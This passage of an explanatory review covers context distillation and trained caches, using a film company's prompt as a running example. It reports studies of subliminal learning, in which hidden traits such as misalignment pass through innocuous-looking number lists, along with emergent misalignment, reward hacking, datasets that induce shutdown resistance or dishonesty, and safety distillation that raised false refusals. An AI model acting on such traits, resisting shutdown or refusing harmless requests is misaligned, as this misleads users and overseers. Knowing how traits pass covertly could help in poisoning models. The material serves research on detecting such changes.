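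In one comparison, Cartridges preserved much more of the information in long documents than eviction methods, which shorten a cache by keeping some of its original keys and values without training new ones. On unrelated queries, however, Cartridges lowered knowledge and instruction-following scores and changed the model's behaviour more than the full, uncompressed text did. Eviction methods kept the model's behaviour much closer to what it was without a document.

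One model, with a cache of patients' records loaded, was asked when the Dalai Lama was born. It quoted an invented passage that combined a pancreatic cancer patient's history with the claim that the Dalai Lama was born in 1955. The correct year is 1935. Another model correctly explained the attraction between electrons in a superconductor but attributed the explanation to a sentence that did not exist in its research papers. A third model, asked for a short biography of "John Doe" without commas, wrote that he had pancreatic cancer and underwent a course of chemotherapy. The biography passed the automatic check because it followed the formatting rules, so a company that measured only accuracy and format would have missed the contamination.

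Cartridges also made the models less likely to decline questions they couldn't answer. Laguna and colleagues asked 50 questions per dataset about documents other than the one in memory, without telling the model it could decline. Models with the full text, no text or an evicted cache declined 36–98% of the time, depending on the condition, while models with a Cartridge declined at most 10%. Cartridges led to far fewer refusals than eviction even where accuracy was nearly equal.

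Neither longer training nor an instruction to use the document only when relevant repaired the damage, though the instruction reduced contamination in some cases. The researchers suggest that attention can effectively switch off a document's ordinary keys and values when a query is unrelated to them, and that trained keys and values lose this property. Their results fit that explanation but do not establish it.

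The 20 articles and stories are the closest match to the film company's prompt, at roughly 4,000 to 7,000 tokens each. At this length, eviction or a plain written summary could preserve the content at least as well as a Cartridge, and the Cartridge still disturbed unrelated answers. A trained cache may therefore have side effects without much advantage for a 6,000-token prompt. However, these models had around 4 billion weights, and their caches held facts from documents. A large model with a cache of film-review examples could behave differently.

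Adapters can do similar harm. When Zheng and colleagues left a document's adapter on for general common-sense questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 72.4%.

### Mixing in other queries, or removing the memory

Laguna and colleagues propose two remedies. The first changes the training data. They add questions and answers from Dolci, a large collection of general instructions, and use the model without the document as the teacher for them. For conversations about the document, the teacher still sees the relevant passage. If γ is the share of the training tokens that comes from Dolci, the mixture is

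D_mixed = (1 − γ) × D_document + γ × D_general

A share of 1% was enough to improve knowledge and instruction following and reduce contamination. The researchers settled on 5%, which preserved most of the Cartridge's usefulness on the document, while very large shares reduced it. They compared all mixtures after the same number of training steps, so extra training does not explain the improvement. The remedy adds no overhead when the model answers queries.

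The second remedy leaves the Cartridge as it is and uses a router to decide when to load it:

1. The model reads the query without the Cartridge, and the router averages the model's internal vectors for the query's tokens.
2. The router compares this average with stored averages for questions about the document and finds the ten most similar.
3. If the mean similarity is below a threshold, the model answers without the Cartridge. Otherwise it reads the query again with the Cartridge loaded.

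The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of general instructions would pass by mistake. On the three long sources, the router accepted over 90% of relevant queries and rejected over 90% of unrelated ones. This brought accuracy on unrelated queries close to that of the model without a document. The extra reading of accepted queries adds little overhead when the queries are short.

When the router rejects a query, the Cartridge is removed and the model's original behaviour is restored exactly. But if the router wrongly accepts an unrelated query, the Cartridge disturbs the response at full strength, and if it wrongly rejects a relevant one, the Cartridge's benefit is lost entirely. Mixing requires no such decision and reduces the disturbance, but does not eliminate it. Laguna and colleagues suggest combining routing with mixing.

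A router is less useful once the company has distilled its prompt into the base weights, because there is no longer a prompt to leave out. The company would have to keep the original model running as well, so that the router could send it the requests that don't need the distilled behaviour. The main way to keep that behaviour where it was wanted is therefore the choice of training data.

That choice has to include queries for which no memory is relevant. Hardalov and colleagues trained patients' Cartridges to work alongside irrelevant ones, but every training example also included the relevant Cartridge, so none covered the case where every loaded Cartridge was irrelevant. When they later loaded a random selection, accuracy on questions about patients whose Cartridges were missing was 27–31%, compared with 37.5% for a model with no patient notes.

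### A two-part loss for the film company

The same idea gives the company a loss for distilling its prompt into weights. The first part makes the student match the prompted teacher on reviews that need a label. The second makes it match the original model, without the prompt, on everything else:

L(θ) = E over x in reviews to label [ KL( p₀(· | C, x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ) ] + λ × E over u in other queries [ KL( p₀(· | u) ‖ p_θ(· | u) ) ]

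Both teachers are the same frozen model p₀, which has the 60 examples C in its prompt only in the first part. λ sets the weight of the second part. Laguna and colleagues' mixture is a version of this loss with λ = γ / (1 − γ), which is about 0.05 when the share γ is 5%.

Suppose the prompted teacher gives a review probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the student gives 0.6 and 0.4. The first part is then about 0.23, and training moves the student towards the teacher. Suppose also that the student opens 5% of its email replies with a bare label, compared with 0.1% for the original model. Counting only whether a reply opens with a label, the second part is about 0.046 before weighting. Reverse KL, which puts the student first in the divergence, would make it about 0.148. Reverse KL more heavily penalises behaviour that the original model would hardly ever show, so it may suit the second part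 even if the company uses forward KL for the first.

Zhao and colleagues tested a closely related loss that combined ordinary fine-tuning with a term that held the model to its original predictions when it had no special system prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the trained behaviour appeared.

| Model and behaviour | First part only: training prompt / other prompts | Both parts: training prompt / other prompts |
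|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0 / 39.4 | 61.0 / 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1 / 50.5 | 64.0 / 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0 / 69.5 | 74.2 / 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9 / 87.1 | 86.7 / 24.5 |

The second part removed most of the spread without weakening the behaviour under the training prompt. It also worked for system prompts it had not covered. Still, the Llama model cheated in nearly a quarter of its answers under other prompts, so the loss does not guarantee that the behaviour stays confined to the training prompt.

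The effect of the penalty depends on where it applies. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues penalised changes on the training task. This stopped reward hacking, but the model gained little accuracy. When they applied the penalty under the default prompt instead, hacking stayed at or below 0.2% and the model kept most of its gains.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) applied similar reasoning to context distillation in *Cortex*, a method from ByteDance. They added general queries, paired with the original model's answers, to the training data. After they distilled 50 new facts one at a time into a 14-billion-weight model, it retained 88.9% of the gain from having the facts in its prompt and 99.8% of its original performance on other tests.

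Even with such a mixture, the form of the update can greatly affect how well the model does on unrelated tasks. On a text game set in a household, two kinds of update each preserved about the whole gain from the prompt in a 20-billion-weight model. The model retained 95% of its performance on unrelated tests when the update added extra units to its layers, but only 23% when it made low-rank changes to the existing weights. The company therefore has to measure off-target change in the model it trained, whatever loss it used.

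### Choosing the other queries

The hardest part of the two-part loss is choosing data for its second term, which has to represent everything outside the task even though the company can train on only a sample. Researchers usually take general instructions from a public collection. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) computed its second term on 1,000 general instructions, about a fifth the size of its task data. In an experiment on addition, Snell and colleagues used 65,536 ordinary instruction examples alongside 10,000 distilled ones. Their model's general score went from 57 to 58, so there was no measurable loss.

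A general collection of queries may miss those most likely to suffer, the ones that resemble the task. Zhang and colleagues distilled instructions to refuse questions about particular people or things, then tested the model on closely related subjects it should still have discussed. Scores on these questions fell by roughly 9 to 20 points out of 100, while accuracy on a broad reasoning test fell by only 0.1 to 3.3 points.

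The film company should therefore include near misses in the training data, such as requests to translate a review, reply to its author or correct its spelling, and emails that mention a film while asking for a refund. The original model would supply the targets for all of them. Adding a short cue to the student's prompt, such as "Sentiment:", would help distinguish the tasks. Without a cue, the same review might appear once for labelling and once for summarising, and no student could match both targets.

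Records of real requests are probably the best source, because they show what else people ask the model to do. The company should keep some kinds of request out of the training data and use them only for testing. Otherwise the company will only measure how well the student behaves on queries it was trained on, which is the weakness the second part was meant to fix. The damage can also be greatest in subjects unrelated to the distilled text. In Laguna and colleagues' tests, a cache made from the Kalamang language materials lowered accuracy most in chemistry, physics and mathematics.

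*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing harmless data into harmful training data could hide the bad behaviour instead of removing it. Models passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the harmful data. The film company has no harmful data, but its student could fail similarly, handling every test email correctly but answering "positive" when a customer pastes in a review.

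### Llama 2 and prompts meant for every query

A developer who distils an instruction to be safe wants it to apply to every query, but probably doesn't want every effect it has. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its models of that name, describes an early way of dealing with this. Meta put a safety prompt, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before adversarial requests, which are written to draw out harmful answers. It then fine-tuned the model to give the resulting safer answers without the prompt.

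When the developers did the same for ordinary, helpful requests, the model's answers got worse and it refused more harmless requests, so they restricted the method to adversarial ones. Even there, it could make a good answer worse, because the model overemphasised the safety prompt and gave general concerns instead. The developers scored the original and new answers with a safety reward model, trained to rate how safe an answer is, and kept the new answer for training only if it scored higher. The method helped most on requests that the model had handled very badly.

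This filter chooses training examples by their effect, whereas the two-part loss chooses them by subject. One weakness is that a model that rates safety may score a vague answer above a useful one. The filter also doesn't preserve the trained model's old behaviour on the requests it leaves out.

In this case, the near misses were harmless requests that look dangerous. False refusals became more common as the developers added more safety data of all kinds. Even with all the safety data, the rate was only about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness tests. False refusals were much more common on 210 borderline requests, such as one for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

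The need for such a prompt can also disappear as the model improves. *MART* (2023), which trained a model over several rounds against automatically generated attacks, used context distillation only in the first round. After that, distillation no longer helped substantially, and the safety prompt risked making good answers worse.

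## Whether hidden changes in the weights can be found

The film company can hold back some kinds of request for testing, but it will only test for changes that somebody has thought of. If nearly every negative review among its 60 examples is about a sequel, a careful reader of the prompt might notice the pattern, but nobody could see it in the distilled weights. If the student then started advising customers against sequels, a test on refund emails would not show it. Fine-tuning experiments have produced changes that neither the training data nor the usual tests made obvious, which gives some reason to worry.

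### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

The most striking case is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from training data that has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in Nature in April, demonstrated it as follows:

1. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. This was the teacher.
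2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers 30,000 times.
3. They discarded every answer that broke the required format, which removed between 23% and 38% of them, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 nano on these lists, without the system prompt.
5. They asked this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The original model named owls in 12% of its answers, and the student did so in over 60%. The researchers tried ten animals and trees, and each student shifted towards its teacher's favourite. Students of a teacher without a system prompt showed no comparable shift, and training on numbers from a teacher that preferred a different animal did not make students choose owls more often.

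The filter left only 16 distinct characters, all digits, spaces or punctuation, so the data could hardly contain a veiled reference to owls. Python code also worked, even after GPT-4.1 had checked each snippet for subtle references to the animal.

Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misbehave on other subjects too, then used it as a teacher to generate number lists. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining data gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the student was instead trained on the teacher's written solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered to keep only correct and harmless-looking ones, the rate was about 8%.

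Training GPT-4.1 nano on the lists changed its favourite animal. As a control, Cloud and colleagues put the same lists into the model's context window as examples, and its favourite animal did not change.

The effect also depends on the teacher and student starting from the same or nearly the same weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share starting weights, passed preferences to each other. GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass its preferences to larger GPT-4.1 models or to Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that the numbers did not contain an ordinary message about owls, since a different model should have been able to pick that up too.

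Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights cannot move against the teacher's change and almost always move partly along with it. The theorem does not directly cover the owl experiment, where the teacher had a prompt and its weights had not changed.

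### Drift along one direction

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, offer an account that does cover prompted teachers. For a request p and a response r, they define the preference gap as

G(p, r) = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

where the average runs over several neutral system prompts. The gap is positive if the owl prompt makes a particular list of numbers more probable. It can be negative for a single list, but the teacher generates its lists with the owl prompt in place, so the average over its lists is

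E[G] = average of KL( P(· | trait prompt, p) ‖ P(· | neutral prompt, p) )

This cannot be negative, so on average the teacher's lists are slightly more likely under the owl prompt. With a single neutral prompt, it is also the initial loss in context distillation, when the student has the teacher's weights but not its prompt.

Liu and colleagues propose that each list nudges the student slightly along one internal direction, roughly the direction in which the owl prompt would move the model, and that these nudges add up. In their tests, a list's gap correlated only weakly with the effect of a single update (0.05 to 0.27). They also sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85. A person who inspected the lists one at a time would therefore find almost nothing,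 even if they could calculate the gap.

This account suggests a defence: penalising drift along the direction during training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty lowered the share of answers naming owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the original model's 1.1%. In a separate experiment with a malicious teacher, it lowered the share of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%. Accuracy on the number task hardly changed for Qwen but fell by about four points for Llama in the animal tests. The defence also requires the developer to name the trait in advance, so it is of little use against a change nobody has imagined.

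Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reached a similar explanation by measuring activations, the intermediate vectors that a model computes for each token. They subtracted the average activations under a neutral system prompt from those under the owl-style prompt. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations had much the same effect as the owl-style prompt. When they removed that vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student no longer acquired the trait. For four of the 16 animals, adding the vector never produced the preference, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

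It isn't clear whether a few-shot prompt works like this. The prompt "You love owls" sets one general attitude, which a single vector may capture well. Sixty labelled reviews demonstrate a rule whose output depends on the review being labelled, so a single vector may capture only part of their effect, such as a general tendency to give short answers.

### How robust the effect is

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for their main experiments, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría used open models in their September 2026 reproduction, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B but found a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. They also tested preferences for people. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald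 Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. For some animals, training reduced the preference instead of increasing it.

They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Students could learn a preference from data that this classifier could hardly distinguish from ordinary numbers.

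*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. These open-model experiments usually trained the students with low-rank adapters, and the result depended heavily on the adapter's rank. A preference for wolves reached 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, near the starting rate of 8.9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. A company that trains every weight may therefore face less risk, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how its service trained the GPT models in the original study.

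Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the preference often appeared only under the system prompt used in training. Students trained with a ChatGPT system prompt at rank 8 named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The researchers present this as evidence that the trait is fragile, and it does often fail to show up in use. But a tester who used Qwen's default prompt would have found nothing wrong with a model that almost always chose wolves under the training prompt.

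### What context distillation has in common with this

The owl experiment has nearly the same design as context distillation, with a prompted teacher and an unprompted student that starts from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues' training inputs were unrelated to the prompt's subject, and so were many of the web pages that Askell and colleagues used to distil their conversations. Suppose the film company's prompt also told the model to flatter gullible customers. A student trained only on the teacher's film labels would never see a flattering sentence, but these results make it unsafe to assume that it could not learn to flatter.

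Two differences work in opposite directions. The first is how much of the teacher's output the student sees. Cloud and colleagues trained on sampled text, while many forms of context distillation match the teacher's full probabilities. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The teacher had a known vector Δ added to its activations, and the student had to recover that vector from the teacher's lists of numbers. The student recovered it almost exactly from a few hundred lists when trained on full probabilities, but remained well short of that after tens of thousands of lists when trained on sampled numbers.

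The reason lies in how the student learns. Its first update points roughly towards FΔ, where F is a matrix that records how strongly each direction affects the predicted numbers. A direction with a small value λ in F barely affects them, so the student learns its part of Δ slowly. After k steps of size η, the recovered share is

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

which approaches 1 for every positive λ. Sampling adds random error. With N sampled tokens, the error in a direction's update has a typical size of √(λ/N). Long training in effect divides the update by λ, which turns this error into 1/√(λN). A direction with a hundredth of the influence therefore needs a hundred times as many tokens for the same precision. Full probabilities have no sampling error, so the student can simply train for longer. Chen and colleagues also found that new samples for old prompts helped as much as samples for new prompts, which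 fits this explanation.

Matching full probabilities may therefore copy both intended and unseen traits more efficiently. This is an inference from a much simpler case, in which Chen and colleagues' teacher had a vector instead of a prompt and their student could change only one vector.

The other difference favours the company, because it wrote or approved the prompt used in context distillation, whereas the person who receives the numbers in subliminal learning may not know what the teacher was like. If the teacher is the original model, it differs from the student at the start only in having the prompt, so any trait that passes to the student must come from a text the company can read. A larger or different teacher model would also differ from the student in ways the prompt does not explain.

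### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment. In this case the bad examples are visible in the training data, but their influence spreads surprisingly far. In the experiment that gave the effect its name, a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

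Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the source of emergent misalignment inside Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model processed the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, these differences lay largely in the same few directions.

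Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its activations. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the model without this fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The harmful training seems to strengthen something the model could already represent, which would explain why the damage is so broad.

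The damage was hard to undo even after the directions had been found. Removing them from the activations of a model already trained on bad advice eliminated only about 36% of its misalignment, and three attempts to edit them out of the weights failed. Removing them during training prevented the misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. These results come from one model, but they are a reason for the film company to keep its old weights, since it may have to go back to them if it finds a harmful change.

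Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the model fitted its bad training data more closely. Changing the training schedule did not produce a model that learned the data equally well but behaved much better elsewhere. The researchers also trained models on real chemistry questions and answers posted online. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment. The most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree, so a reader who approved them as safe would have been wrong.

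With a distilled prompt, the developer can catch the problem earlier, before any training begins. Some models misbehave when the prompt contains harmful examples, and the developer can observe this in the teacher. Such misbehavior is reason enough to stop, though its absence doesn't prove that the student will behave well.

### Predicting side effects from the data

The chemistry answers suggest that reading training data does not reliably predict its effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated search to produce datasets that look ordinary but cause a particular behaviour outside their subject. Each dataset had about 150 requests and responses. They either fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on candidate datasets and measured what changed, or trained another model to write data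 that would cause the change. Some methods adapted subliminal learning.

The result was 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and answering as if it were the 19th century. One dataset consisted of everyday questions with unremarkable answers, and a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. The researchers also tried five models besides the small one, and 72% of the datasets caused the same side effect in all five.

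They then showed 64 datasets to machine learning researchers, who had to choose which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. Many datasets caused several behaviours, so the main score counted any of them as correct, and random guessing would have been right half the time.

| | Any behaviour the dataset caused | Only the behaviour the search had aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
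| 21 machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The model did much better than the people, though the first column overstates its performance because, when it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of these datasets happened to cause. In an open-ended test on the whole collection, another model listed four possible side effects without seeing the eight options. For 19% of the datasets, none of its guesses matched.

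These datasets are a hard test because the search favoured data whose effects are difficult to predict. Ordinary film reviews were not selected this way, and many of the side effects were modest or did not reappear when the researchers retrained. But the problem also occurs without a deliberate search. According to Ye and colleagues, a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used in training Claude Opus 4.7 made the deployed model more dishonest. The film company could reasonably ask a strong model to predict side effects from its prompt and training data, since this costs little, but it should treat the answer as a list of things to test.

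### Describing the difference between two models

Another approach is to train first and then search for whatever has changed. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated this search so that nobody has to name the side effect in advance. Their procedure compares a model before and after a change:

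1. Collect many prompts and group them by topic or meaning.
2. Have both models answer the same prompts in free text.
3. For each group, show about 20 pairs of answers to another language model, which writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
4. Give the hypothesis to a judging model along with new answers from the same group, without revealing which model wrote them. The judge scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.
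5. Keep the hypothesis only if the scores separate the two models better than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.
6. Have a language model summarise the surviving hypotheses as a short list of themes.

The fifth step matters because a language model asked to describe a difference will nearly always describe one. The correction is meant to limit false findings to about 5% of those that pass it.

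Pope and colleagues first checked the procedure on differences they had created. They gave one copy of a Gemini model a system prompt with a particular personality and compared it with an unprompted copy. In all four runs for each of 36 personalities, the procedure identified the personality from prompts about other traits. They then applied it to three models that other methods had changed. The table shows how many hypotheses survived, averaged over three runs.

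| Change to the model | Statements about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Openings about people and groups (50) | Questions that invite common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The edited model is the most relevant case. Someone who changes ten facts wants nothing else to change, but this model's free-text answers changed in ways that a standard test missed. The test compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when the model is asked whether it agrees with statements about personality and values, and these barely moved. In free text, the model often drifted into politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union (one of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania). It also described entertainers as political figures, turned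 conversations into questionnaires, and was more willing to justify harm or deception.

A yes-or-no test can miss such changes because it checks only the first word of an answer. The film company could easily make this mistake, since its student normally outputs a single label. It should have the student write full replies to emails and other requests, even if it plans to use the student only for labels.

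The procedure costs about $0.09 per hypothesis, so the 200 hypotheses in the table would cost around $18. Its main weakness is that it finds only changes that the chosen prompts reveal. The Harry Potter model seemed unchanged on the statements about values, but when completing texts about people, it more often left blanks or got facts wrong. Pope and colleagues also warn that the procedure may miss rare failures. If a fault appears in one answer in a thousand, a sample of a thousand answers has a 37% chance of containing none, and it takes about 3,000 answers to reduce that chance to 5%. Even a fault that appears in the sample may be too rare to produce a statistically significant hypothesis.

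A fault that appears only with a particular cue would be even harder to find. Nief and colleagues' student models show how much can depend on the system prompt, so the company should run the comparison with each system prompt it uses. A surviving hypothesis can help tell two models apart even if parts of it are wrong, so somebody still has to read the answers.

### Measuring changes that answers do not show

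A model's probabilities may reveal a change that its answers do not show. Liu and colleagues measured a model's drift using the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of answers. After training on a malicious teacher's numbers, Llama 3.1 hardly ever gave malicious answers, but by this measure it had still moved along the corresponding direction. But the measure is imperfect. In one comparison, a Gemma model named tigers slightly more often while its measured drift went down.

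Blank and colleagues' method, which uses activations, suits a distilled prompt well because it needs the teacher's prompt. They calculated one vector for the change that the prompt causes in the original model and another for the change that training caused in the student:

v_teacher = average of [ h₀(prompt, x) − h₀(neutral prompt, x) ]

v_student = average of [ h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h₀(neutral prompt, x) ]

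Here h₀ and h_student are the two models' activations on the same inputs x. During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. This did not happen when the teacher was unprompted. Resetting the student's activations along its own vector to their original values removed more than half of the acquired preference.

The film company could calculate both vectors for its 60 examples. If they point the same way on unrelated emails, the student has taken on the examples' general effect there. If the student's vector is large and points in a different direction, training has changed the student in a way that the examples do not explain. Blank and colleagues did not use their method for this purpose, and an average can hide changes that affect only a few inputs. The company would also have to go back to the answers to learn what a change means, because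 the vectors don't show it.

Other methods, several of which Ye and colleagues cite, try to identify what a model has learned by comparing its weights before and after training, without access to the training data.

### The prompted teacher as a reference

Comparing a model before and after ordinary fine-tuning shows what changed, but not which changes the developer should have expected, because the training data gives the desired answers only to its own questions. When a prompt is distilled, the company has a second reference, because it can still run the original model with the 60 examples in its prompt. For any query, it can compare the answers of the original model, the prompted teacher and the student.

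Suppose a customer asks whether to see a sequel. The table shows three possible sets of probabilities that the reply advises against seeing it, and the resulting KL divergences.

| Original model | Prompted teacher | Student | KL(student ‖ original) | KL(student ‖ teacher) | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% | 0.154 | 0 | The examples |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 0.154 | 0.154 | The training |
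| 10% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0.116 | The examples affect the teacher, but this effect did not reach the student |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the company could compare the new model only with the original, and the first two rows would look identical. Comparing it with the teacher as well distinguishes them. In the first row, the company can search its examples for sequels, correct the imbalance and distil again. In the second, editing the examples would probably not help, and the company should examine its training inputs and method. The third row is a failure if the query was a review to label, but for an email it is the result the two-part loss is meant to produce.

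The company can turn this into a search. For each query u, with the original model p₀, the examples C and the student p_θ, it calculates

score(u) = min( KL( p_θ(· | u) ‖ p₀(· | C, u) ), KL( p_θ(· | u) ‖ p₀(· | u) ) )

The score is high only when the student differs from both references. For a longer reply, the student can write the text and the company can average the divergences over its tokens, as on-policy distillation does in training. The company could run 100,000 old requests through this calculation without labelling any of them, then read the hundred with the highest scores. Using probabilities also helps with rare faults, because a rise in the chance of a harmful opening word from 0.01% to 1% is visible even if the word never appears in a sampled answer.

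This score would miss the case in the first row of the table, because the student there matches its teacher. The company therefore also needs to compare the teacher with the original model, which it can do before spending anything on training. Pope and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their test with Gemini, between a model with a personality prompt and the same model without it. Their procedure could also compare a student with its prompted teacher and describe the differences, though they did not try this.

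An answer that matches the teacher's can still be wrong. If the original model mistakes sarcasm for praise and the examples do not correct this, all three answers will contain the same mistake. Some differences are harmless, and the student may even label some reviews better than the teacher does, so the company will have to separate these differences from real faults. The comparison also requires running the original model. If the company depends on a provider that later withdraws that model, it can no longer make the comparison, even though it still has the prompt.
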